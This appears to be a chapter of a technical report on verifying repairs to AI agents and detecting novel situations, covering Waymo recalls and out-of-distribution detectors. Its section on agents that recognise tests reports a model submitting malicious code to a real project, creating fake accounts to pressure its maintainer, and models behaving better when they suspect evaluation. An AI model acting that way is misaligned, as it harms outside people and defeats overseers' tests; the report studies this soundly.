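Old failures can return when an agent trains on new ones, because the same parameters determine how it handles both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The Go defenders largely avoided it. Each could usually beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones if it searched at least about 16 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to training data that still contained games from every previous round. RARE, a method by Gros and colleagues, takes a similar precaution by returning to the ordinary starting positions more often when the agent does badly from them.

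Rehearsing every old failure in training becomes harder as repairs accumulate. If developers reserve 10% of a million training episodes for old failures, 100 failures get 1,000 episodes each, but 10,000 failures get only ten each. Developers can then reserve a larger share, which somewhat reduces ordinary performance, or group failures by cause and rehearse a few examples from each group. Grouping relies on those examples to preserve the repairs for the rest of the group, so developers must keep testing the cases they no longer rehearse.

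## Checking whether a repair has worked

Developers who have repaired the warehouse robot can check the repair in four steps:

1. Before repairing anything, they sort the known failures into kinds and set some whole kinds aside. They use these only for testing, never for making the repair.
2. They rerun the failures that prompted the repair, along with those from all earlier repairs.
3. They compare failure rates before and after the repair at equal exposure, meaning the same number of chances to fail.
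4. They write down in advance what result will count as success.

A test of a repair needs to hold out whole kinds of failure, not just single cases. Suppose the developers have 1,000 recorded collisions of ten kinds, train on 900 and test on the other 100. If the robot learns a separate trick for each kind, it will pass the test without having learned anything that helps with an eleventh kind. If the developers instead train on eight kinds and test on the other two, a robot that learns this way will fail.

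The number of held-out kinds also limits what the test can show, however many cases each contains. If the robot handles all ten randomly chosen kinds, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar kinds it still fails on is 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. With thirty kinds, the bound is about 10%. Once developers have adjusted the repair to improve its results on the held-out kinds, they need new ones for further tests.

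Each old failure needs several reruns, because whether a run fails depends partly on chance. An agent that used to fail in 30% of runs from some situation will pass a single rerun 70% of the time without any repair. It takes nine reruns to bring the probability of passing them all without a repair below 5%.

The best way to equalize exposure is to run the old and new versions side by side. In a simulator, both can face the same situations. On the road, developers can give the update to a random half of the fleet, so that weather, holidays and policing affect both halves alike. But the other half then keeps a known fault during the comparison.

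Without such a comparison, a useless repair can look effective, because repairs usually follow an unusually high number of failures. Suppose traffic violations occur at random, averaging one a month in each of 100 cities. About eight cities will have three or more in a given month. If the developers update only the cars in those eight, violations there will probably fall to about one per city the next month, even if the update does nothing. A team that checks the count every day and declares success as soon as it looks low will also mistake chance for improvement. The team can prevent this by choosing the measure and the length of the test beforehand.

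### The school-bus fault

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

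The fault came from an ordinary software update that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and as a result it sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and made it drive on.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, which occurred on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It knew of 12 related traffic tickets, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

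### How many clean days are enough

Twelve citations in 51 days is a rate of 0.235 a day. If the fix changed nothing and citations arrive independently at a steady rate, the probability of t days without one is e^(−0.235t). This falls below 5% after 13 days. To show that the fix cut the rate by at least 90%, Waymo would have to rule out a rate of 0.0235 a day, which would take ten times as many days without a citation.

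The table shows how much exposure with no citations is needed to support each claim at the 5% level. The weekday column ignores holidays. The last column uses NHTSA's October 2025 estimate that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week.

| Claim | Clean calendar days | Clean weekdays | Clean miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate fell | 13 | 10 | 3.6 million |
| It fell by at least half | 26 | 19 | 7.3 million |
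| It fell by at least 90% | 128 | 93 | 36 million |
| It fell by at least 99% | 1,274 | 924 | 364 million |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the old rate as known exactly. Allowing for chance in the 12 citations raises 13 days to 15, and 128 days to 145. The 51 days also begin and end with a citation, which makes the old rate look higher, and include ten days when some cars already had the fix, which makes it look lower.

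A good repair can easily fail this test. If the repair removes 95% of citations, the chance of 128 days without a citation is only 22%, and if it removes 99%, the chance is 74%. The developers should therefore decide beforehand what to do if a citation occurs. One option is to allow a single citation and extend the test to 202 days. Passing this longer test would support the same claim of a 90% reduction.

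School holidays matter because a car can't pass a stopped school bus on a day when no buses run. The 13 days after the fix reached the last car ended on 30 November and included only four of the ten school days needed in a district that closed for all of Thanksgiving week. The 128 days ended on 25 March 2026, but 93 school days would have taken until late April, allowing for Thanksgiving, two weeks at the new year and a week in spring.

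A larger fleet collects evidence faster. At three million miles a week, it covers 36 million miles in 12 weeks instead of 18. Growth can also hide an improvement, because the weekly count stays the same if mileage doubles while violations per mile halve. Miles are still a crude measure, since a car on a freeway at midnight meets no school buses. The best denominator would be the number of times a car met a bus with its stop arm out.

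### What happened after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could count violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). At least seven were not among the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report, so the two counts measured different things.

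According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, five of the Austin violations happened after Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 in all. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page from the federal accident investigators, lists incidents on 12 and 14 January. In the first, the car drove on after a remote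 human assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

That incident had a different immediate cause from the fault in the recall report. A repair can completely remove one cause of a failure while another cause still produces it. The parking-lot session could not have shown whether the repair had worked either. Even 200 staged meetings without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 1.5%, and a parking lot probably lacks much of the traffic that made the original fault appear.

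The Austin figures also show how much the choice of exposure matters. The district's count rose by five between its memo of 20 November and the middle of January. At the old rate of 12 in 51 days, about 13 would be expected in those eight weeks, and the chance of five or fewer is about 1%. This looks like a clear improvement. But if the schools closed for Thanksgiving week and two weeks at the new year, there were only 24 school days, in which about eight violations would be expected. The chance of five or fewer is then 21%. (The comparison is rough, because the old rate counts only citations that Waymo linked to the fault, while the five include Austin violations of any cause.)

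NHTSA opened a new investigation, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public and includes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

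NHTSA's statement shows that the fix did not end the violations, but the fix may still have reduced them. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. If there had been 12 incidents in the 51 days before the fix and 13 in the 354 days after, most would have come after it even though the daily rate had fallen by 84%.

Waymo's reply is substantial evidence if it is complete. In a district with a typical calendar, the period from April to early November contains about 95 school days, just over the 93 needed to show a 90% reduction. However, a citation-free period looks better when it is counted from the last citation than when its start date is fixed in advance. Citations also depend on cameras and police, so a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving one. If violations continued for months after November 2025 and then stopped, a later change probably caused part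 of the improvement. That change could have been another software update, new instructions to remote staff or different routes.

Waymo and the school district also judged the repair by different standards. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The district wanted the cars off the road at school-run times until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law. A 90% reduction might be enough for Waymo, but it would not satisfy the district. The district's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but we can't use the public counts to tell whether Waymo's cars are better than human drivers, because nobody has published how many stopped buses each group encountered.

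### The freeway closures

Waymo's trouble with freeway closures shows how a repair can miss a related kind of failure. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in the Phoenix area drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving and later lifted the restrictions after making improvements (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026).

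The company had apparently gone 28 days without a known entry. Under the formula used for the school buses, five clean days would have been enough to show an improvement after six entries in nine days. But the restrictions had reduced the cars' exposure, and the formula assumes that entries are independent. All 13 entries occurred on three dates, so cars probably met the same closure, or similar ones, on the same day. Rejecting "no change" takes nine clean days if the 13 entries in 38 days are counted separately, but 38 clean days if each of the three dates is counted as one event.

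The May entries also differed in kind from those in April. A sign at a closed ramp and a row of cones across an open freeway mean the same thing to a driver, but they produce different sensor data. If Waymo had held out cone closures while repairing the ramp-sign failure, testing on them might have exposed the gap before 18 May.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It reported two possible causes, which could occur together: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it did not recognise the construction zone. The two causes need different repairs, since better recognition of cones does not help a car that recognises the closure but prioritises another hazard. Waymo again restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall entry, gives 16 June as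 the start of the software update.

More entries into construction zones followed. In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* says the department acted because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The incident with the patrol car didn't involve a ramp sign or cones.

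Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). The same week, it filed a second closed-freeway recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles and followed 11 entries into closed lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo attributed the entries to unusual circumstances. It reported no collisions or injuries from them and was still developing the remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

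The June update did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. If all 11 entries came between 16 June and mid-November, the daily rate was about a fifth of the spring rate, even though the fleet had grown by 16% since June. But public counts don't include freeway miles driven or closures met, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate the more important rate of entries per mile or per closure. The counts also omit entries that nobody noticed and closures that a car avoided only by luck.

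Waymo could answer much of this by publishing how many closures its cars met and how many they entered, broken down by type of closure and software version. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent closures without an entry would put the entry rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The pause on freeway driving will bring entries to zero but provides no evidence about the next repair, because the cars will meet no closures.

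### Agents that recognise a test

Language models' ability to recognise tests complicates the evidence that newer models are safer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines one such case. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

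Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work that it uses to continue a long task. The edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue.

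After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds when asked directly. But with 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Testers therefore can't check a repair just by asking a model what it should do.

Replaying an attack from midway is a demanding check, because a model that would not begin an attack may still continue one. In the replays, six of the seven models often continued the attack, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In an earlier study, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage attempts 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

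Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour extends beyond the original incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The researchers could not confidently attribute this fall to better alignment (whether a model acts as intended), because the newer Claude models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs.

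An invented example shows how much of an apparent improvement could come from the model recognising tests. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 60% of runs and never suspects a test. A new model misbehaves in 1% of runs, suspects a test in 90%, and always behaves well when it suspects one. It therefore misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing, so the real improvement is sixfold rather than sixtyfold. If it suspected a test in 98.3% of runs, test recognition could explain the whole fall in misbehaviour. A score of zero can mislead for the same reason. If a model behaves well in all 300 runs but suspects a test in 90% of them, only 30 runs are informative, and they are compatible with misbehaviour in about 10% of unsuspecting runs.

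Testers can't reliably tell from a model's written reasoning whether it suspects a test, because it may recognise one without writing this down. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true share of runs in which it suspected a test is uncertain.

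Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more freely than it would attack real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, but in 89% of runs it also said that its tools' results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

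## Detecting that a situation is new to the agent

The developers of the warehouse robot can't find and repair every failure before the robot starts work. To handle the rest, they can add a detector that runs alongside the robot and raises an alarm in time for a fallback to take over. Such a detector may check whether the input is unusual, whether the robot is unsure what to do, or whether it is about to fail.

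### Unusual, unsure or about to fail

Each of these can be true without the others:

- A visitor walks through the warehouse in a carnival costume. Nothing in the training data looked like this, but the robot treats the shape as a person and stops. The input is unusual, yet the robot is sure what to do and does it safely.
- A pillar stands in the middle of an aisle that the robot uses every day, with equal space on both sides. The robot is unsure which way to go, but the situation is familiar and both choices are safe.
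- The robot passes the end of a shelf at full speed, as it has thousands of times, while a worker hidden behind the shelf is about to step out. Everything the robot senses is familiar and it is sure of its action, but it is about to hit someone.

The third question matters most for safety. Answering it directly usually requires examples of failures, which are scarce. Most detectors therefore measure how unusual the input is or how uncertain the agent is, and they work only to the extent that these measures correlate with failure.

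Sometimes the training data do not determine what would count as a failure. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Everything the robot has seen is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. A detector can flag the vase as new, but the robot needs more information to decide what to do about it.

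### Scores for a single input

The simplest score is the agent's own confidence. A network that chooses among K options produces a number f_k for each, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c)

where the sum runs over all K options. The detector raises an alarm if the largest probability is too low. With outputs of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 94%. Outputs of 10, 7 and 6 also give 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The energy score, log Σ exp(f_c), keeps the overall level, which tends to be higher for familiar inputs. It is 4.1 in the first case and 10.1 in the second, so a detector that uses it can treat the first input as less familiar.

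Computing a network's confidence takes very little compute, but ordinary training does not ensure that this confidence is low on inputs unlike its training data. For example, rotating a handwritten digit can make a network classify it as a different digit with high confidence.

Disagreement among several models is another measure of uncertainty. Developers train, say, five copies of the agent from different random starting points and compute the spread of their outputs. The copies tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of five agents' predictions of future reward into a score, αμ + βσ, for deciding when to call for help. Training several copies multiplies the computation required, and comparing them misses any mistake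 they all share.

Other scores measure how unusual the input is. Many of them use the network's internal features, a list of numbers z that the network computes from the input before choosing an action. The Mahalanobis distance from the training examples is

√[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

where μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. Suppose two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A difference of 5 in the first feature gives a distance of 5, but the same difference in the second gives only 0.5, because that feature often varies this much.

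This distance works poorly if the training examples form separate clusters. If the robot has trained only in bright halls and dark storerooms, a half-lit corridor may be close to the overall mean even though no training example resembles it. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by averaging the distances from z to the k closest training examples, but the detector must then store the examples and search them.

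A learned density model estimates p(x), how densely the training data lie around the input x. The detector flags x as new when log p(x) is low.

The last common score is the error in predicting the outputs of a fixed random network. Developers give a network g random weights, leave it untrained, and train a second network f to reproduce g's outputs on familiar inputs. The score for an input x is ‖f(x) − g(x)‖, the distance between the two outputs. Because g's outputs are arbitrary, f has to learn them from examples, and it is trained only on familiar inputs. If a cleaning robot trained with white and grey towels, f should match g well on those and less well on a green one. The score fails to flag a new input if f happens to match g on it too.

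### Foreign images that look more likely

The density score can rank inputs in the wrong order, even though it seems the most principled of these. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. The model then assigned higher density to photos of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to the CIFAR-10 photos.

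They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density. The model averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 photos that it had not trained on and 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house-number image a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical photo of the kind it had trained on. A detector that raised an alarm at low density would not have flagged the house numbers.

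Two other types of density model made the same mistake, and averaging five models did not help. The mistake also occurred with other pairs of image collections, such as when a model was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photos, which received a lower density. Images of a single colour received the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension (fewer bits means higher density).

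Nalisnick and colleagues explain this with an approximation. If the new and the training images have the same mean, the average log-density of the new images exceeds that of the training images by about

½ · Tr[H(Σ_new − Σ_train)]

where H describes how the model's log-density curves around the mean, the two Σ are covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Log-density curves downwards from a peak, so H is negative, and images that vary less than the training images get a higher density. House numbers have roughly the same mean as the CIFAR-10 photos but vary less in all three colour channels. The explanation also predicts that fading a photo towards grey should raise its density, and it did.

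A simpler model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the density model has learned this distribution perfectly. If new images have a variance of 0.8 instead, their log-density is higher by 3,072 × 0.2/2, or about 307, on average, which makes their density about 10^133 times as high.

Yet the model would almost never generate such an image. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and in so many dimensions the volume near the centre is tiny. Nearly all training images lie about 55 units from the centre, while the new ones lie about 50 units away. In this example, a detector that also raised an alarm when the density was too high would catch the new images.

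Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for real image models in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They show that when data can vary in only a few independent ways, a model can assign the region around them a very high density but very little probability. Their detector therefore combines the density with an estimate of the number of independent ways to vary near the input. Another explanation is that some of these models learn how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what the picture shows. *Resultant* (2024) reviews several explanations and describes the fundamental cause as unresolved.

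### Errors that build up over a run

A detector for an agent has to evaluate a sequence of inputs and actions, in which each action affects the next input. Suppose a robot arm that learned from human demonstrations starts 1 mm off course, and its error grows by 5% at every step. The error reaches about 11 mm after 50 steps and 13 cm after 100. Each step is only slightly worse than the one before, but the arm gradually reaches positions that no demonstrator showed it.

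In CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin, the agent cannot change course in the air, so it may fall into lava several steps after a bad jump. The 2019 study of five-agent ensembles found that they did not significantly reduce such catastrophes compared with a single agent. The study's tentative explanation is that the delay makes the danger harder to learn than in a grid world where harm follows one step after the mistake.

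A detector can combine evidence from several steps by adding up the scores in a sliding window. Suppose the score is normally 1, a flash of glare produces a single reading of 6, and an object slipping from the gripper produces ten readings of 3. A detector that looks at one step at a time can't catch the slip without also reacting to the glare. Over a ten-step window, the total reaches 15 with the glare and 30 with the slip, so a threshold of 20 separates them. But summing delays detection, because the slip takes six steps to push the total above 20.

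Adding up the scores from the whole run is less useful. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that such totals identify failed runs mainly because failed runs last longer, so the alarm comes late.

A detector also has to measure the agent's uncertainty differently when the agent has several good options. Many robot policies can generate different plans for the same situation, so a detector can sample a batch of plans and compare them. However, the variance of the plans can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose half the plans pass the pillar one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. The variance of their sideways positions is 1 m², although every plan is good. If the plans are instead scattered evenly between those two positions, many of them hit the pillar, yet the variance is only 0.33 m².

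Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy. They divide the possible actions into bins and calculate −Σ p log p, where p is the share of plans in each bin. With 20 bins, the plans split between the two clear options have an entropy of 0.69, and the evenly scattered plans have an entropy of 3.0.

### Detectors on robots

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested how well a detector can work if it learns only from successful runs. Their method, FAIL-Detect, calculates a score at each step and compares it with a threshold that changes over the run. They tried nine scores on robot arms trained on demonstrations, in four simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a towel and wiping up a spill).

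They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, so guessing gives 50%. Choosing the best score for each setting, they reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer would have to choose a score before knowing which works best.

The most consistent score came from a density model that avoids part of the problem with the house numbers. The model transforms an input x into z, which resembles random noise from a standard bell curve if x is familiar. Its log-density is the log-density of z as noise plus a correction for how much the transformation stretches or compresses space around x. In Nalisnick and colleagues' main model, the noise term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photos, as it should be, but the correction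 outweighed this difference. Xu and colleagues use only ‖z‖², which corresponds to the noise term, and apply it to the robot's visual features and joint positions instead of raw pixels. Leaving out the correction doesn't fully solve the problem, because Nalisnick and colleagues also built a model whose correction was the same for every image, and it still assigned higher density to house numbers.

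On the real robots, most of the detectors did worse in new conditions when their thresholds had been set under ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. Some detectors then raised an alarm in nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Still, a detector that treats every green towel as a failure is detecting unusual inputs rather than predicting whether the robot will fail.

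Römer and colleagues try to separate the two questions with FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only when recent inputs have been unusual, as measured by the random-network score, and the robot's plans have also been scattered, as measured by their entropy. FIPER learns only from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

Across five tasks, FIPER raised an alarm in 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones, a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. In the failures it caught, the alarm came after 30% of the maximum run time on average. When either sign was enough for an alarm, the detector caught nearly every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs. Requiring both signs greatly reduces false alarms, but it can't catch a failure in which the robot's uncertainty is low, such as the collision at the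 end of the shelf.

Balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. Römer and colleagues chose every method's window length and threshold type based on how well they worked on these same five tasks. The comparison between methods is fair, but all would probably do worse on a new task.

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, constantly face new tasks, so raising an alarm at every new task would make the robot useless. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network to recognise failure from the model's internal features, using both failed and successful runs. The features of failing runs tend to lie in the same region even when the tasks differ, so the detector can work on tasks it has not seen.

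The *SAFE* study compared this detector with most of the scores described above. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50. Each figure is an average over up to four combinations of model and simulator.

| Score | Tasks used to train the detector | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
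| Lowest confidence in any output token | 56 | 62 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80 | 67 |
| Nearest neighbours (by angle between feature vectors) | 81 | 74 |
| Learned density | 80 | 71 |
| Error against a random network | 75 | 66 |
| Spread of ten sampled plans | 71 | 71 |
| *SAFE*, judging each step separately and adding up the results | 81 | 78 |
| *SAFE*, with a network that remembers earlier steps | 82 | 77 |

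The model's own confidence was barely better than guessing. Distance, density and random-network scores did well on tasks from the detector's training and much worse on others, which suggests that they had partly learned to recognise the tasks. In the study, these scores also compared each input with failed runs as well as successful ones, an advantage that a pure novelty detector lacks.

*SAFE*'s four-point lead over nearest neighbours on unseen tasks is less secure than it looks, because most of it comes from one simulator, where each test held out only one task per robot. Nearest neighbours did better with one of the other models. One version of *SAFE* adds up its results over the run, so it might also benefit from failed runs lasting longer. But the version with memory does not add them up and did almost as well, so run length probably explains little of the result.

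A detector also has to be fast, because a robot has to act several times a second. *SAFE* takes less than a millisecond per step, while sampling ten plans instead of one makes the two models tested take 1.5 and 2.2 times as long. An earlier detector, STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. It samples 256 plans at each step, which took 1.45 seconds in Xu and colleagues' simulations, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their density score. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that two signals that take little computation are enough for early warning: how consistent successive plans are and how large the planned movements are.

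A consistent plan can still be wrong, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs STAC with a vision-language model that answers questions about whether the task is progressing, based on video of the robot. This catches a robot that keeps repeating a useless movement, but Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and can detect a failure only once it is visible.

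Novelty scores can also supplement monitors for language models. A guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, may miss kinds of harm that were not in its training data. In a study listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, a guard model caught 39% of harmful cases on its own. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, raised this to 45%. Using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters gave a smaller improvement.

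### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

Detectors have particular trouble when an agent acts competently towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this kind of behaviour in CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent often jumped past it and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as going for the coin.

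Plaut describes experiments with Pavel Czempin and other colleagues on whether an agent can notice this problem and ask for help. At each step, the agent could continue or hand over to a mentor, another agent that knew the real goal and played the rest of the level. Since helping takes the mentor's time, the researchers compared methods by the average reward each achieved for a given amount of help. As a baseline, some agents decided at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

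Two simple methods did best. One asked for help when the agent's highest action probability fell below a threshold. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation. The more elaborate detectors, including an ensemble and methods that measure distance from the training data, did no better than asking at random.

The second method works because the agent is more likely to ask for help in levels that take longer. If it asks with a probability of 1% at each step, an agent that reaches the coin after 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked, while one that misses the coin and is still playing after 300 steps has a 95% chance. Help therefore goes mostly to agents that are stuck.

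Plaut suggests that the elaborate detectors failed because the change was subtle. A small yellow object had moved, whereas researchers usually test such detectors on images of an entirely different kind. The ensemble's members may also have agreed on the wrong goal, since they all trained on levels where going right worked.

This is strong evidence that good results on standard image tests do not carry over to agents. It is only weak evidence for asking at random intervals, which succeeds only because running to the wrong end of a CoinRun level does no harm and so leaves the agent time to ask. If the wrong goal led the agent straight into lava, it would usually ask too late. Even the best methods had only moderate success.

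### What no detector can learn

Some of these difficulties would remain with any detector. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of novelty from ordinary examples alone. Detection is learnable in the paper's sense if a single training method, trained only on ordinary examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The method must do so for every combination of ordinary and new inputs under consideration.

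No method can learn the best detector from ordinary examples alone if some inputs can come from both ordinary and new situations. Suppose 10% of ordinary images and 50% of images from new situations are blurred. If 1% of the images the agent sees come from new situations, a blurred image is ordinary about 95% of the time, so the best detector raises no alarm. If half of them do, a blurred image comes from a new situation about 83% of the time, so the best detector raises an alarm. The ordinary training examples are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two detectors.

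In the proof, the expected loss of a detector is

(1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where α is the share of new inputs, and R_in and R_out are the detector's average losses on ordinary and new inputs. For a detector trained only on ordinary examples, this is a straight line in α, because the training can't depend on α. But the lowest achievable loss bends where the best choice changes, as it does for the blurred images, and a straight line can't follow the bend.

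Detection can be impossible even when ordinary and new inputs never overlap. The two kinds of input might be interleaved too intricately for a detector of limited flexibility to separate them. The detector then has to misclassify some inputs, and the best compromise again depends on how common new inputs are. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), by the same team, extends these results to detectors that only have to rank new inputs as more unusual than ordinary ones.

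Fang and colleagues also identify assumptions under which detection becomes learnable:

- There are finitely many possible inputs, ordinary and new inputs do not overlap, and the detector is flexible enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10^7,400 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the guarantee might require far more examples than anyone could collect.
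- Ordinary and new inputs are separated by at least some fixed distance within a bounded space. With enough training examples, every ordinary input has one nearby, so a nearest-neighbour detector can treat anything farther away as new.
- Some available detector makes no mistakes on either ordinary or new inputs, and neither the space of inputs nor the density of the data within it is unlimited.
- There are only finitely many possible distributions of ordinary inputs, and for each of them, a single detector comes close to the lowest possible loss on ordinary inputs and on every allowed kind of new input. In this setting, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

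In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the number of examples needed may differ from case to case. Learning is then possible in principle, but developers who don't know which case they face can't tell when they have enough examples.

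For agents, the most useful assumption is probably that a gap separates new situations from ordinary ones, and whether the gap appears depends on the features that the detector measures. Each additional feature makes the ordinary inputs harder to cover. A grid with ten evenly spaced values per feature needs 100 examples for two features and ten billion for ten. But with too few features, new situations may look the same as ordinary ones. Almost any set of features can distinguish a flooded street from a dry one, but distinguishing a road worker holding up a portable stop sign from a pedestrian leaning on a fixed one requires features that represent who is controlling the traffic.

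## Calibrating uncertainty and setting the alarm threshold

The developers of a detector have to decide which of its scores should raise an alarm. To do so, they need to know how likely the agent is to fail at a given score and how bad a needless stop is compared with a failure. Raw scores rarely give the probability of failure. For example, a network's largest softmax probability may be 94% in cases where the network is right only 70% of the time.

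### Calibration and calibration error

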